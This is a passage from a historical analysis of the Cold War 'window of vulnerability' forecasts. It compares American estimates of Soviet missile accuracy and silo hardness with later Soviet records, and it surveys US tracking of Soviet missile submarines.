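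In the most alarming projection, from 1978, the agencies calculated that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads on each, while about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos would survive an American attack. The figure of 17 looks too low even on pessimistic assumptions. Each Soviet warhead would need an 87 per cent chance of destroying its target, including the chance that its missile works. If the missiles were 85 per cent reliable, about 22 silos would survive even if every warhead that arrived destroyed its target. The analysts presumably either assumed more reliable missiles or expected Soviet crews to replace the ones that failed.

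The 1981 estimate was more restrained but gave an earlier date. It projected that a "well-executed strike" with two warheads per silo would already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s.

### When the window would open and close

Before the first Soviet MIRV entered service, forecasters were already predicting when this danger would arrive. The 1971 dates in the table come from records published by the National Security Archive.

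| Made in | Made by | When American ICBMs would be vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1971 | Defense Department | Mid-1970s |
| About 1971 | Intelligence agencies | Late 1970s at the earliest |
| 1974 | Intelligence agencies | Mid-to-late 1980s |
| 1978 | McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser | In less than five years |
| 1981 | Intelligence agencies | Mostly vulnerable already |
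| 1983 | President's Commission on Strategic Forces | Probably vulnerable already |

The Pentagon's first date passed without the threat appearing. The agencies then postponed theirs by about ten years, but brought it forward again after the 1977 tests. By 1980 the usual view was that the window would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union had enough accurate missiles, and close in the mid to late 1980s, when new American missiles arrived. The closing date was therefore based on the American procurement schedule, and many of the people who gave it were arguing for those new missiles.

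### Objections and replies

Many critics accepted that Minuteman was becoming vulnerable but denied that it mattered much. In December 1980 the CIA estimated that American forces could destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value without relying on ICBMs. Nitze did not dispute that the United States would keep a secure force for attacking cities, but he argued that no president would use it, because killing millions of civilians would be close to genocide and would bring the destruction of every American city.

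That reply holds only if the president would see the Soviet strike as limited. In 1974 Schlesinger had told Congress that an attack with a one-megaton weapon on each silo might kill about 800,000 people. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who advised the government on weapons, noted in a paper for the Joint Committee on Defense Production that later studies of a militarily effective attack gave between 3.5 million and 22 million deaths. A Soviet planner would have had to bet his country that an American president would absorb losses on that scale and then decide how to respond by comparing throw-weights.

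Garwin also doubted that the attack would work because of the fuze, which the standard formula leaves out. A fast, accurate warhead has to explode within a few hundred feet of the silo, and no barometric fuze could judge its height well enough at that speed. A radar fuze could, but the defender might jam it. That left a contact fuze, which Garwin proposed to defeat with some 150 rows of thin steel rods around each silo. A warhead would hit a rod and break up before it could explode, and the steel would cost about $60,000 per silo. For better protection, buried charges could throw ten tons of steel pellets into the warhead's path. Slower warheads would be easy targets for guns, and wind would blow them off course. In a 20-mile-an-hour wind, one that took 50 seconds to fall would land about 1,500 feet off.

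These ideas had weaknesses, some of which Garwin pointed out himself. The attacker could clear the rods with an earlier explosion, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences appeared to forbid the guns and pellets. But these defences were cheap, and the United States could have installed them faster than the Soviet Union could build new missiles. A forecast that assumed American silos would stay as they were in 1976 left out this possible response. Garwin was surprised by how little interest the Defense Department showed, given how much its secretaries talked about Minuteman's vulnerability.

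Other technical objections concerned how the attack would work in practice. Nobody had ever practised the timing needed to keep warheads from destroying one another, so it was a large assumption that the attack would be "well-executed". Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, told the National Security Council in December 1975 that Soviet leaders would find such an attack very hard to carry out. He added that if the United States launched its Minuteman missiles on warning, those missiles alone would cause 80 million Soviet casualties.

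Nitze appealed to secret studies on these operational questions. He told senators that two senior officers who knew the Pentagon's war games had found his loss figures consistent with the games. Members of Congress could not see the war plan, so they could not check.

The argument over the political value of the advantage depended on what Soviet leaders believed. In August 1977 Nitze told Brown that 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties would be a very different outcome from the reverse, and that the United States would act differently in the two cases. Brown thought nobody could tell catastrophes of that size apart, and that the estimates were far too uncertain to try. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that a lead in missiles would help only if the war stayed limited to military targets, which the leading side could not guarantee. Nitze answered that Jervis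 was assuming Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

Nitze saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as confirmation. *The Nitze Scenario* argues more convincingly that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev feared a pro-American government on his border and had concluded that détente was already dead. Brown and Jervis had the stronger argument. Nitze's case required Soviet leaders to be confident that an untested attack would work and equally confident that the victim would not retaliate, but he had evidence only that they prepared seriously for war.

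### Launch under attack becomes policy

The cheapest way to deal with vulnerable silos was to launch the missiles before Soviet warheads arrived. In 1970 Brown argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a Soviet attack "relatively risky and unattractive". That year Nitze called the idea "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he conceded that Minuteman's vulnerability might force the United States into it. By 1974 he thought it might be wise to build missiles that crews could launch on warning but that would stay unarmed until they received a further command in flight.

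A Pentagon study in June 1978 concluded that a credible capability might help deter an attack but could not replace more survivable missiles. The president would have only minutes to decide. If communications with him failed, his authority would have to pass to a successor who was alive, reachable and well briefed on the warning system. The Defense Department decided to treat the option as a stopgap. According to the National Security Archive, a version using only Minuteman missiles entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979.

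William Odom, a military assistant in the White House, wanted to remove it at once. He doubted the warning systems and pointed out that many of the missiles would land on empty Soviet silos. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first would destroy many of the American warheads arriving in the second. His superiors did not act on his memo. On 9 November, about a month after he wrote it, the American warning centre produced a false alarm of a Soviet attack.

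It is doubtful that launching on warning would have worked. A Pentagon review in 1981 found the prospects poor both in a surprise attack and with American forces already on high alert. In the high-alert case, the attack on American command and communications systems came three and a half minutes after the first Soviet submarine missile left the water. No combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning accordingly said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launching on warning, but would keep Soviet planners unsure. That uncertainty may have been enough, because a Soviet leader could count on destroying 90 per cent of the silos before their missiles left only if he was sure that the Americans would wait.

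Nitze's scenario influenced the war plans in another way. Odom and his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, discussed it by name. The Carter administration put much effort into limited nuclear options so that a president who had lost the ICBMs could attack something other than cities.

### Five thousand shelters

The more expensive answer was a new missile, the MX, which carried ten warheads and was accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. It would be as exposed in the old Minuteman silos as the missiles it replaced, so the argument was mostly about where to put it. In 1976 Nitze had suggested building many cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random. The Pentagon planned a very large version of this, which von Hippel describes as 200 missiles on huge transporters, moving among 5,000 shelters along 8,000 miles of specially built road.

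With 25 shelters for every missile, an attacker who could not tell which were occupied would have to strike them all, using 5,000 warheads at one per shelter or 10,000 at two. The Soviet Union had slightly over 5,000 ICBM warheads by 1983, and American intelligence expected about 10,000 by 1988 if the Soviets ignored SALT II's limits. The shelters therefore made sense only if something capped the number of Soviet warheads. SALT II would have helped by limiting each SS-18 missile to ten warheads, but Nitze dismissed that provision and campaigned against the treaty because it did not cut Soviet throw-weight. Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

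Nevada and Utah, where the shelters would have gone, rejected the plan. The Reagan administration then proposed placing the missiles in silos so close together that warheads attacking one silo would disable those aimed at its neighbours. This effect had been a leading objection to the forecast. The proposal collapsed in Congress. Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser, recalled in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH that it left a good deal of rancour towards the Defense Department.

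### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 Reagan asked Scowcroft to lead a commission that would decide how to base the MX missile. Its members and advisers included Brown, Kissinger and Schlesinger, who had disagreed about Minuteman for a decade. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which reported in April, accepted the forecast about silos. It judged that the Soviet Union could now probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos with part of its own ICBM force, and that the United States could not do the same to Soviet silos even with its entire ICBM force.

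The commission rejected the usual practice of assessing the silos by themselves. In excerpts republished by NIPP, an American defence institute, it explained that the bombers and ICBMs protected each other. If the Soviet Union delayed its submarine missiles so that they hit the bomber bases just as its ICBMs reached the silos, most of the alert bombers would already have left. If it fired them early enough to catch the bombers, it faced the problem that Bunn and Tsipis also described, and Moscow could not count on the president to leave his ICBMs in their silos once the airfields had been hit. The commission called such a reply launch after attack. It does not depend on radars or satellites, so it avoids the main objection to launching on warning.

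Podvig credits the commission with settling the issue by reporting that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. That is fair if "disarming" means destroying the whole American arsenal. But the commission kept much of Nitze's political argument. It warned that if the Soviet Union alone could destroy hardened targets, its leaders might be tempted to threaten a limited attack in a crisis. It wanted the MX so that the United States could threaten such targets too.

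The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Reagan's endorsement of the report says that 100 MX missiles were to go in existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming. On the forecast's own terms this was a strange remedy, because it would put 1,000 warheads in 100 known places, and 20 SS-18s could attack every silo with two warheads. For the longer term, the commission proposed a small missile with a single warhead, to be ready by the early 1990s. This made more sense, because an attacker would again have to use more warheads than he destroyed. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) singled out this proposal for praise. The United States never deployed the small missile, but it put 50 MX missiles into Minuteman silos, starting in 1986.

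## What Soviet records later showed about the window

During the Cold War, nobody in the West could check the American estimates against Soviet figures. In 2008 Podvig did so, using documents from the Soviet defence bureaucracy, and concluded that the window of vulnerability had never existed. American intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and greatly overestimated the strength of Soviet silos.

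### The Kataev papers

The documents belonged to Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who designed missiles in Dnepropetrovsk, Soviet Ukraine, until 1974. He then worked on missile programmes for the Communist Party's Central Committee in Moscow until 1990, and died in 2001. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University acquired his papers in 2002. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists 20 boxes, including diaries in which Kataev recorded tables of test results. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009), Kataev deposited half the collection himself, and the journalist David Hoffman arranged for the other half to leave Russia. Hoffman cautioned that the papers are not comprehensive and that some are fragments or drafts.

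Nearly all of Podvig's figures on accuracy and silos come from one document in box 8 of Kataev's papers. That is a narrow base, though he also used interviews and the official histories of Soviet design bureaus. The papers are good evidence of what Soviet officials thought their weapons could do, but weaker evidence of war plans, because the General Staff wrote those and Kataev worked for the party.

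### How accurate the missiles were

Soviet engineers recorded a missile's "maximum error", which is about 2.3 times its CEP, so Podvig divided the Soviet figures by 2.3 to make them comparable with American ones.

| Soviet missiles | In service from | American estimate of CEP | CEP from Soviet records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1974–75 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
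| Improved versions of all three | 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Last SS-18 and silo-based SS-24 | 1988 | – | 220 m |

The top row reflects badly on Team B, the outside panel of 1976. The agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles, and their error grew after the panel reported.

The Soviet Union eventually built missiles as accurate as the Americans feared, but it decided to develop them only in 1983 and deployed them in 1988. American intelligence partly corrected itself in 1985, when it raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390, which is within the range in the Soviet records. By then the old estimate had already influenced the debate over the MX.

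### What the error was worth

Suppose a Soviet warhead destroys a Minuteman silo whenever it lands within 300 metres. With the 220-metre CEP of the high American estimate, the kill-probability formula gives

SSKP = 1 − 0.5^((300/220)²) = 1 − 0.5^1.86 ≈ 0.72

With 370 metres, the figure in Soviet records for the improved SS-18, it gives

SSKP = 1 − 0.5^((300/370)²) = 1 − 0.5^0.66 ≈ 0.37

Using two warheads per silo raises the chance of destroying it to about 0.92 on the American estimate and 0.60 on the Soviet one. If only 85 per cent of the missiles work, the chances fall to 0.85 and 0.53. An attack on 1,000 silos would then leave about 150 intact on the American estimate and about 475 on the Soviet one.

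The 300 metres is a reasonable assumption. Von Hippel gives about 1,000 feet, or 305 metres, as the accuracy needed against a silo hardened to 2,000 psi. The overpressure formula gives about 270 metres for a 0.4-megaton warhead against such a silo, and about 325 metres for a half-megaton warhead against one that fails at 1,500 psi. The improved Soviet missiles had those yields, and analysts have used both hardness figures for Minuteman.

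| Lethal radius | CEP | One warhead | Two warheads | Two warheads, 85% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270 m | 220 m | 65% | 88% | 80% |
| 270 m | 370 m | 31% | 52% | 46% |
| 300 m | 220 m | 72% | 92% | 85% |
| 300 m | 370 m | 37% | 60% | 53% |
| 325 m | 220 m | 78% | 95% | 89% |
| 325 m | 370 m | 41% | 66% | 58% |

Changing the lethal radius shifts the figures in the last column by 9 to 12 percentage points, while the mistake about accuracy shifts them by about 30. Even the highest figure for the real missiles is well below the lowest figure for the missiles as the Americans estimated them. To make up the difference, the lethal radius would have to be about 505 metres, which corresponds to a silo that fails at roughly 430 psi.

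Podvig ran a fuller version of this calculation using the actual make-up of the Soviet force in each year. He assumed silos that failed at 1,500 psi, 85 per cent reliability and no interference between warheads, which favours the attacker. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, he got roughly the results in the intelligence estimates, so the disagreement is about the inputs, not the method. American intelligence had reported that a Soviet strike in 1981 would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force. With the Soviet figures, Podvig found that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

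It took until 1991 because the accurate missiles entered service slowly. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 58 of the new SS-18s and 56 of the silo-based SS-24s. Each carried ten warheads, for a total of 1,140, or about one for every Minuteman silo. Aiming one of these and one older warhead at each silo would destroy about 74 per cent of the silos, again assuming a 300-metre lethal radius and 85 per cent reliability.

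A Soviet planner who tried to make up for poor accuracy with more warheads would have used up most of the reserve that was supposed to deter the president from retaliating. On the same assumptions, he would have needed four of the 370-metre warheads per silo to destroy 77 per cent of the silos, or 4,000 of the slightly more than 5,000 ICBM warheads the Soviet Union had in 1983. Each extra warhead would also have had to get past the explosions and debris from earlier ones.

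The Soviet accuracy figures are also limited because the flight tests covered only about 6,300 kilometres, from Baikonur in Kazakhstan to the Kura range in Kamchatka, while Soviet and American missile fields were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart. Podvig notes that the CEPs would have to be recalculated for the full range, but the details needed are not available. The correction would probably lower the estimated accuracy, since a small error in speed when the engines cut out usually produces a larger miss over a longer flight. If the error grew in proportion to distance, which is only a guess, a CEP of 370 metres would become about 500, and two perfectly reliable warheads would have a 39 per cent chance of destroying a silo. The tests also could not reveal an error specific to the Arctic route that every warhead would share.

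### Weak silos

The second half of the forecast was that the Soviet Union would still have a large missile force after the two sides attacked each other's silos. This depended on the hardness of the Soviet silos, which American estimates put at 5,000 psi and in some cases at 15,000 to 25,000 psi. The Kataev papers give a count.

| Silo hardness | Number in 1979 | Number in 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
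| 1,500 psi | 334 | 424 |
| 900 psi | 284 | 284 |
| 450 psi | 200 | 110 |
| 150 psi | 60 | 60 |
| 30 psi | 520 | 500 |
| Total | 1,398 | 1,378 |

In both years, roughly four silos in ten would have failed at 150 psi or less. A 1985 plan to harden every silo to 1,500 psi in the 1990s was apparently never carried out. American intelligence estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Using the Soviet figures, Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived in 1979, and that the number was falling. (He calls this about 40 per cent lower, but 300 is less than half of 650.) The comparisons of surviving throw-weight that alarmed Nitze therefore underestimated how many American missiles would survive and overestimated how many Soviet ones would.

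*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a study based on interviews with retired Soviet officers, designers and officials, gives part of the explanation. One interviewee recalled that Marshal Grechko, the defence minister, had refused to let anyone harden silos beyond 28 psi, which agrees well with the 520 silos at 30 psi. At a meeting in 1966, a deputy minister complained that better silo protection would cost as much as 72 more launchers. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the main missile research institute, replied sarcastically that the deputy minister could build even more launchers out of wood.

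The interviews are less consistent about the later silos. One expert remembered about 700 psi, while General Vladimir Dvorkin, of the rocket forces' research institute, said that some facilities in the 1970s could withstand about 5,700 psi, though he may have been thinking of special structures. Kataev described silos of more than 3,400 psi for the few missiles designed to broadcast launch orders. For ordinary silos the written count is more reliable, and another of Kataev's documents also gives 100 atmospheres, or about 1,500 psi, as the existing standard.

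### What Soviet planners wanted

Poor accuracy does not show that Soviet intentions were defensive, because a government can want a first-strike capability and fail to get one. Podvig's argument about intentions rests mainly on Soviet spending. Soviet designers built the missiles of the 1970s so that crews could launch them within three minutes of a nuclear attack on the silo. From 1977 to 1979 the Soviet Union ran nuclear tests to find out how radiation affected missiles and their electronics, then spent years redesigning guidance systems that had proved too fragile. It also built warning radars, satellites and several independent ways of sending a launch order.

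The Soviet Union put less effort into accuracy. Engineers tested a radar-guided warhead between 1978 and 1980, but the ministry then shelved it. The papers list a circular error probable (CEP) of 80 to 130 metres for a later design of this kind. With a CEP of 100 metres, a single working warhead would have a better than 99 per cent chance of destroying a silo with a 300-metre lethal radius, according to the kill-probability formula. Podvig thinks that a state intent on counterforce would not have dropped such a project.

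Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. A state that planned to strike first would also want missiles that worked after a nuclear explosion, because it would expect retaliation. Engineers may have shelved the guided warhead because it did not work well enough, and they revived the idea in 1984, though the Soviet Union never deployed it. The mobile missiles are stronger evidence against a plan to strike first. The main one, Topol, carried a single warhead with a CEP of 350 to 430 metres, so it was poorly suited to attacking silos. Its main advantage over a silo-based missile was a better chance of surviving an attack.

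Soviet plans for the size of the force were also less ambitious than American analysts expected. Planners in the early 1970s wanted 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and meant to stay at that level. The American analysts saw steady growth and assumed it would continue.

The retired officers mostly supported this picture. They told Hines that the Soviet political leadership did not want to start a nuclear war and had little confidence of surviving one. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to order retaliation for a simulated American attack that had killed 80 million Soviet citizens. According to General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, Brezhnev's hand shook and he asked several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

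Testimony like this deserves some suspicion because the men were old and were explaining their own careers. Some of their dates also look too early. Several said that the Soviet Union could launch on warning by the mid-1970s, but Podvig found that its warning satellites began limited operations only in 1978. The interviews and the documents are not fully independent, because Kataev helped Hines arrange the interviews and gave some himself. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) adds that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the project, was not persuaded by one of its main findings, that the defence industry rather than the high command drove the size of the Soviet arsenal.

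The analysts who read Soviet plans as preparation for fighting a nuclear war were right about more than Podvig's conclusion suggests. Hines found that Soviet leaders rejected mutual vulnerability as a goal and tried to limit the damage they would suffer. Until about 1980 Soviet strategy included pre-emption, an attack on American forces that seemed about to fire, and the military apparently never gave up the option completely. A pre-emptive strike would have aimed at missile silos, airfields and command centres. Burr and Savranskaya stress that this differed from an unprovoked first strike, and they point out that the American war plan also had a pre-emptive option. The difference would have offered little reassurance in a crisis in which each side suspected the other of being about to fire.

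In the early 1980s the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, asked Dvorkin's institute to model an attack on the American missile fields, a scenario close to Nitze's. The missiles would fly on a flattened path to shorten the warning time. The institute reported that the flattened path would ruin their accuracy and reliability, and it advised against planning such a strike.

Soviet tests from 1964 to 1966 are poor evidence against that advice, because Soviet silos of the time could withstand only about 30 psi. Engineers set off large conventional charges around silos and found that a nuclear explosion on the ground within a kilometre would very probably disable the missile, often by jamming the silo door. A CEP of 370 metres would be ample if that were true of Minuteman. But the overpressure formula gives a lethal radius of about 1.4 kilometres for a half-megaton warhead against a 30 psi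 silo, so the tests don't show that a stronger silo would fail at the same distance.

The Soviet General Staff nevertheless concluded from the same work that Minuteman was a first-strike weapon. Satellite photographs showed American silos with light covers, fairly close together and close to their control centres, and Soviet officers decided that nobody would build silos like that to ride out an attack. They went on calling Minuteman a first-strike weapon for two decades. Team B was inferring Soviet motives from Soviet hardware in the same way.

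### The threat to Soviet silos

Soviet planners had better reason to worry about their silos than the Americans did. By 1980, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the Soviet Union had about 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, while the United States had 24 per cent on ICBMs and half on submarines. An equally effective attack on each side's silos would have destroyed about three times as large a share of the Soviet arsenal as of the American one.

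American missiles were also getting more accurate. The Mk12A warhead, fitted to Minuteman missiles in the late 1970s, was by Leitenberg's figures almost certain to destroy a silo hardened to 300 psi. About 580 Soviet silos were weaker than that. The MX followed in 1986 and the submarine-launched Trident II in 1990. According to von Hippel, these two missiles opened a real window of vulnerability for Soviet silos. Kataev told Hines that, by Soviet estimates, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

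The Soviet command system would have limited retaliation further. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' scientific committee, calculated that after a full-scale American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. Dvorkin's institute put the figure at 10 per cent. Both figures are far below Podvig's estimate of 300 surviving ICBMs, mainly because surviving missiles could not be used if the order to fire never arrived.

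Scholars still disagree about how much such an advantage mattered. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) reviews a book by Brendan Green, who argues that the late Cold War balance was delicate enough to make competition for nuclear advantages rational. Charles Glaser, one of the reviewers, replies that the balance was sturdier than Green claims, and he doubts that advantages mean much once both sides have large forces. The Soviet evidence partly supports both views. Soviet officers certainly thought the balance was delicate. But 2 per cent of 1,400 ICBMs is still 28 missiles, many of which could have carried several warheads, and no American planner could have counted on a figure that low.

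### Missiles on trucks and trains

The Soviet Union had been trying to build a mobile ICBM since the 1960s. Work on the first serious candidate, the Temp-2S, began in 1969, and at one point planners wanted about 260 of them by 1985. The missile was unsatisfactory, and Moscow agreed in SALT II to give it up. In 1977 designers began work on Topol, which travels on a large truck. They first flight-tested it in 1983, and the army began to deploy it in 1985. A rail version of the SS-24, with ten warheads per missile, followed in 1987 and 1988.

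Von Hippel's view that the mobile missiles were a response to the MX and Trident II does not quite fit the dates, because Topol entered service before either. Soviet engineers were responding to a threat they expected. Researchers had warned in the late 1960s that American MIRVs would endanger silos, and the Mk12A and plans for new American missiles added urgency in the late 1970s.

The United States was ambivalent about the result. *Negotiating Primacy* cites internal papers in which Reagan administration officials hoped that the Trident II would push Moscow to replace large silo-based missiles with smaller mobile ones. They called this stabilising, because mobile missiles are harder to destroy and their owner has less reason to fire them early. Yet American negotiators had obtained a temporary ban on deploying mobile ICBMs in a protocol to SALT II, and they probably sought another in the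 1980s.

A Soviet memorandum from about 1990, which Podvig (2021) translated in *A note on mobile missiles*, describes the mobile missile force, which had 243 Topols and 24 rail-mobile missiles. A full Topol division had 36 missiles and a patrol area of 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Switzerland. A rail division had four trains of three missiles each, with up to 10,000 kilometres of track and about 350 places to stop. Only about 20 per cent of the regiments were normally on patrol. The rest stayed at their bases, ready to launch from there, and would have left in a crisis.

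The memorandum describes these missiles as a weapon for retaliation after an attack has landed. In that case they were to carry out 90 per cent of the rocket forces' tasks, which meant hitting up to 80 targets in the United States. Podvig thinks this figure counts only the missiles on patrol, since about 50 Topols with one warhead each and one train with 30 warheads make 80. The goal was 200 targets, which he considers arbitrary because a country not deterred by 80 warheads is unlikely to be deterred by 200.

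Soviet officials considered halving mobile missile patrols because they feared accidents and sabotage. They also expected American satellites to make relying on mobile missiles risky from about 2000, and planned to return eventually to silos, this time hardened to 5,000 atmospheres (more than 70,000 psi).

### How the forecast fared

The claim about capability was wrong the whole time people were making it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union could probably have destroyed about half of the Minuteman silos if everything had gone to plan. The United States would still have had several hundred ICBMs, as well as its submarines and bombers.

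The predicted date for the window was about ten years too early. The intelligence agencies had come closest in 1974, when they expected the danger in the mid-to-late 1980s. Their revisions after Team B and the 1977 flight tests made the forecast less accurate, just when it had the most influence on policy.

The United States never closed the gap the way the forecasters wanted, with better-protected land-based missiles. But the submarine-launched Trident II could destroy silos, and it arrived a year before Soviet ICBMs reached the feared capability. From then on, a president who had lost his ICBMs could have struck the remaining Soviet silos instead of having to choose between attacking cities and doing nothing. The Soviet Union broke up the year after the Trident II arrived.

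Neither the documents nor the interviews contain any sign that Soviet leaders felt able to exploit Minuteman's weakness politically. This is not proof, because Kataev's papers are not a full record of what the Politburo discussed. Still, Nitze's argument depended on Soviet leaders trusting their missiles to work, and their missile advisers did not have that trust.

The Soviet forecast that American missiles would threaten Soviet silos was much more accurate. That threat did not lead to American primacy, partly because Moscow had started work on a remedy early. The Topol missile took eight years to develop and entered service a year before the first MX.

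## How well the United States could track Soviet missile submarines

To disarm the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to destroy its missile submarines (SSBNs) as well as its missiles in silos and on trucks. Most civilian experts thought it could not destroy the submarines. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 1983 called it "inconceivable" that anyone could covertly trail a whole fleet for long. By then American attack submarines had been secretly following individual Soviet SSBNs for more than a decade. According to Polmar and Moore's *Cold War Strategic ASW*, even top secret navy documents did not mention these operations until the late 1970s.

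Analysts overrated the attacker in the missile gap and the window of vulnerability, but outside experts on submarines underrated the U.S. Navy's ability to attack Soviet missile submarines, because the navy kept its successes in anti-submarine warfare (ASW) secret. How badly they underrated it depends on whether the navy, which could follow some of the submarines, could have sunk all of them.

### Noisy submarines and narrow exits

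A submarine's pumps, turbines and gears shake its hull, which passes the vibration into the water. *The Third Battle* (Coté 2003) describes how the US Navy quietened its nuclear submarines from the early 1960s by mounting the engine plant on a flexible raft inside the hull. The raft made the submarines larger, more expensive and a few knots slower. The work took years of attention to every pump and pipe but, as a senior navy official admitted in 1965, no secret technology.

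Soviet designers put less effort into making submarines quiet than American planners had expected. The second generation of Soviet nuclear submarines, first deployed in 1968, included the 16-missile SSBN that NATO called the Yankee. By some measures, American submarines had a larger advantage in quietness over these boats than over the first generation. As secretary of the navy in 1965, Paul Nitze, later the best-known advocate of the "window of vulnerability" thesis, testified that American crews had been practising against their own submarines, which were perhaps harder opponents than Soviet submarines.

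Geography also helped the United States track Soviet submarines. Until 1972 the missiles on these submarines had short ranges, so a submarine from the northern bases on the Kola Peninsula had to sail around the top of Norway, through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and far into the Atlantic to threaten the United States.

### The tracking chain

The navy listened at these exits with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of underwater microphones (hydrophones) on the seabed. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. Sound waves in the layer between keep bending back towards its middle, so they can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. An early SOSUS array had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable. Computers on shore separated the steady tones of machinery from the background noise of the sea.

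An array off Andøya in northern Norway followed in 1964, and in 1965 the navy decided to cover the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap. Coté counts 22 SOSUS installations by 1974 and 36 by 1981. Before these installations existed, submarines and aircraft had to make the first detection themselves, and the navy could not afford enough of them to watch the exits all the time. In October 1962 five Soviet submarines sailed from the Kola Peninsula to the Caribbean, and nobody detected them until they met American forces around Cuba.

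SOSUS gave only the rough area where a submarine was, so patrol aircraft or attack submarines then had to find it. Patrol aircraft dropped floating hydrophones, called sonobuoys, and compared the bearings from several of them to work out the submarine's position. An attack submarine could stay with the target much longer, following from behind, where the target's sonar was weakest. The quiet Sturgeon class, 37 boats built between 1967 and 1975, made this routine. From the late 1960s some attack submarines also pulled a long line of hydrophones, called a towed array, which picked up fainter sounds than a sonar on the hull could. The submarines' recordings went into a library of Soviet submarine noises, which helped analysts recognise a class and sometimes an individual boat.

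Other sources gave warning before a submarine reached the arrays. Satellites photographed boats preparing for sea, and shore stations took bearings on their radio signals. From 1952 to 1976, Norwegian ships listened to Soviet electronic signals in the Barents Sea with CIA support. Long and Green describe two alleged taps on Soviet naval cables, one in the Barents Sea and one in the Sea of Okhotsk, which yielded information on the timing and tactics of patrols. Most of what signals intelligence contributed is still secret.

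The navy needed to combine all this quickly enough to act on it. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes the fusion centres that did so. The first regional centre opened at Rota in Spain in 1970. The Ocean Surveillance Information System became a worldwide network when another opened at Kamiseya in Japan in 1972. It also had centres in London, Norfolk and Pearl Harbor. A central office in Maryland issued daily and weekly reports on Soviet submarine operations. In July 1980 the navy began a daily report that focused on submarines in Soviet home waters and how ready they were for sea.

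### What the documented trails show

In 2000, the navy released heavily censored reports of two trails for a Smithsonian exhibition on a century of American submarines. Polmar and Moore summarise both. In one, satellites and Norwegian listeners had led the navy to expect a Yankee, a Soviet missile submarine, and in March 1978 the USS Batfish went out with a 1,100-foot towed sonar array to intercept it. Batfish made contact in the Norwegian Sea on 17 March and followed the Yankee for 51 hours before losing it in a severe storm. A patrol aircraft from Iceland joined the search, and Batfish regained firm contact late on 21 March. It then followed the Yankee without a break for 44 days and 8,870 nautical miles, including 19 days when the Yankee was on alert within or near missile range of the United States.

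Over the seven weeks, Batfish had firm contact about 95 per cent of the time. The Yankee's behaviour made this easier. For most of the patrol, it sent out loud pulses from its active sonar every one to three hours, which was highly unusual for a Yankee. It also came to periscope depth twice a day and checked for followers on a rigid schedule. When Polmar later asked the captain of Batfish, Thomas Evans, about a crisis or a war, Evans said, "You bet they would change their tactics and procedures."

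The other report concerned the USS Guardfish, which trailed a Soviet cruise-missile submarine, not an SSBN, in the Pacific from 12 May to 6 June 1972. The navy chose both reports for a celebration, so they are not a fair sample. Polmar and Moore also record that Soviet SSBNs sometimes entered the Atlantic and Pacific undetected, and that American crews sometimes lost a trail. In October 1986 the USS Augusta was following a Soviet attack submarine in the North Atlantic when it reportedly collided with an SSBN it had not detected. Long and Green cite at least three collisions in 1970 between American submarines and the boats they were trailing as a sign of how common trailing was, but the collisions also show how uncertain the trailing crew could be about the other boat's exact position.

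Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, remembered much more complete tracking. Ford and Rosenberg quote him as saying that his staff could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and had an attack submarine on those at sea. He felt "very comfortable" that he could do serious damage to the SSBN force at short notice. His account is better evidence of what a senior commander believed than of what would have happened, since it is a recollection and no one ever carried out such an attack. The US acoustic advantage was also shrinking by then. Coté's study, in the version published in 2000, refers to a "happy time" for American ASW in its chapter on 1960 to 1980 and to "acoustic parity" in its chapter on the next decade.

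### From tracking some to sinking all

A disarming strike would have had to sink every Soviet missile submarine at sea at almost the same moment, before any of them could fire. If the attacker has a chance *p* of sinking each of *n* submarines in time, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking them all is *pⁿ*.

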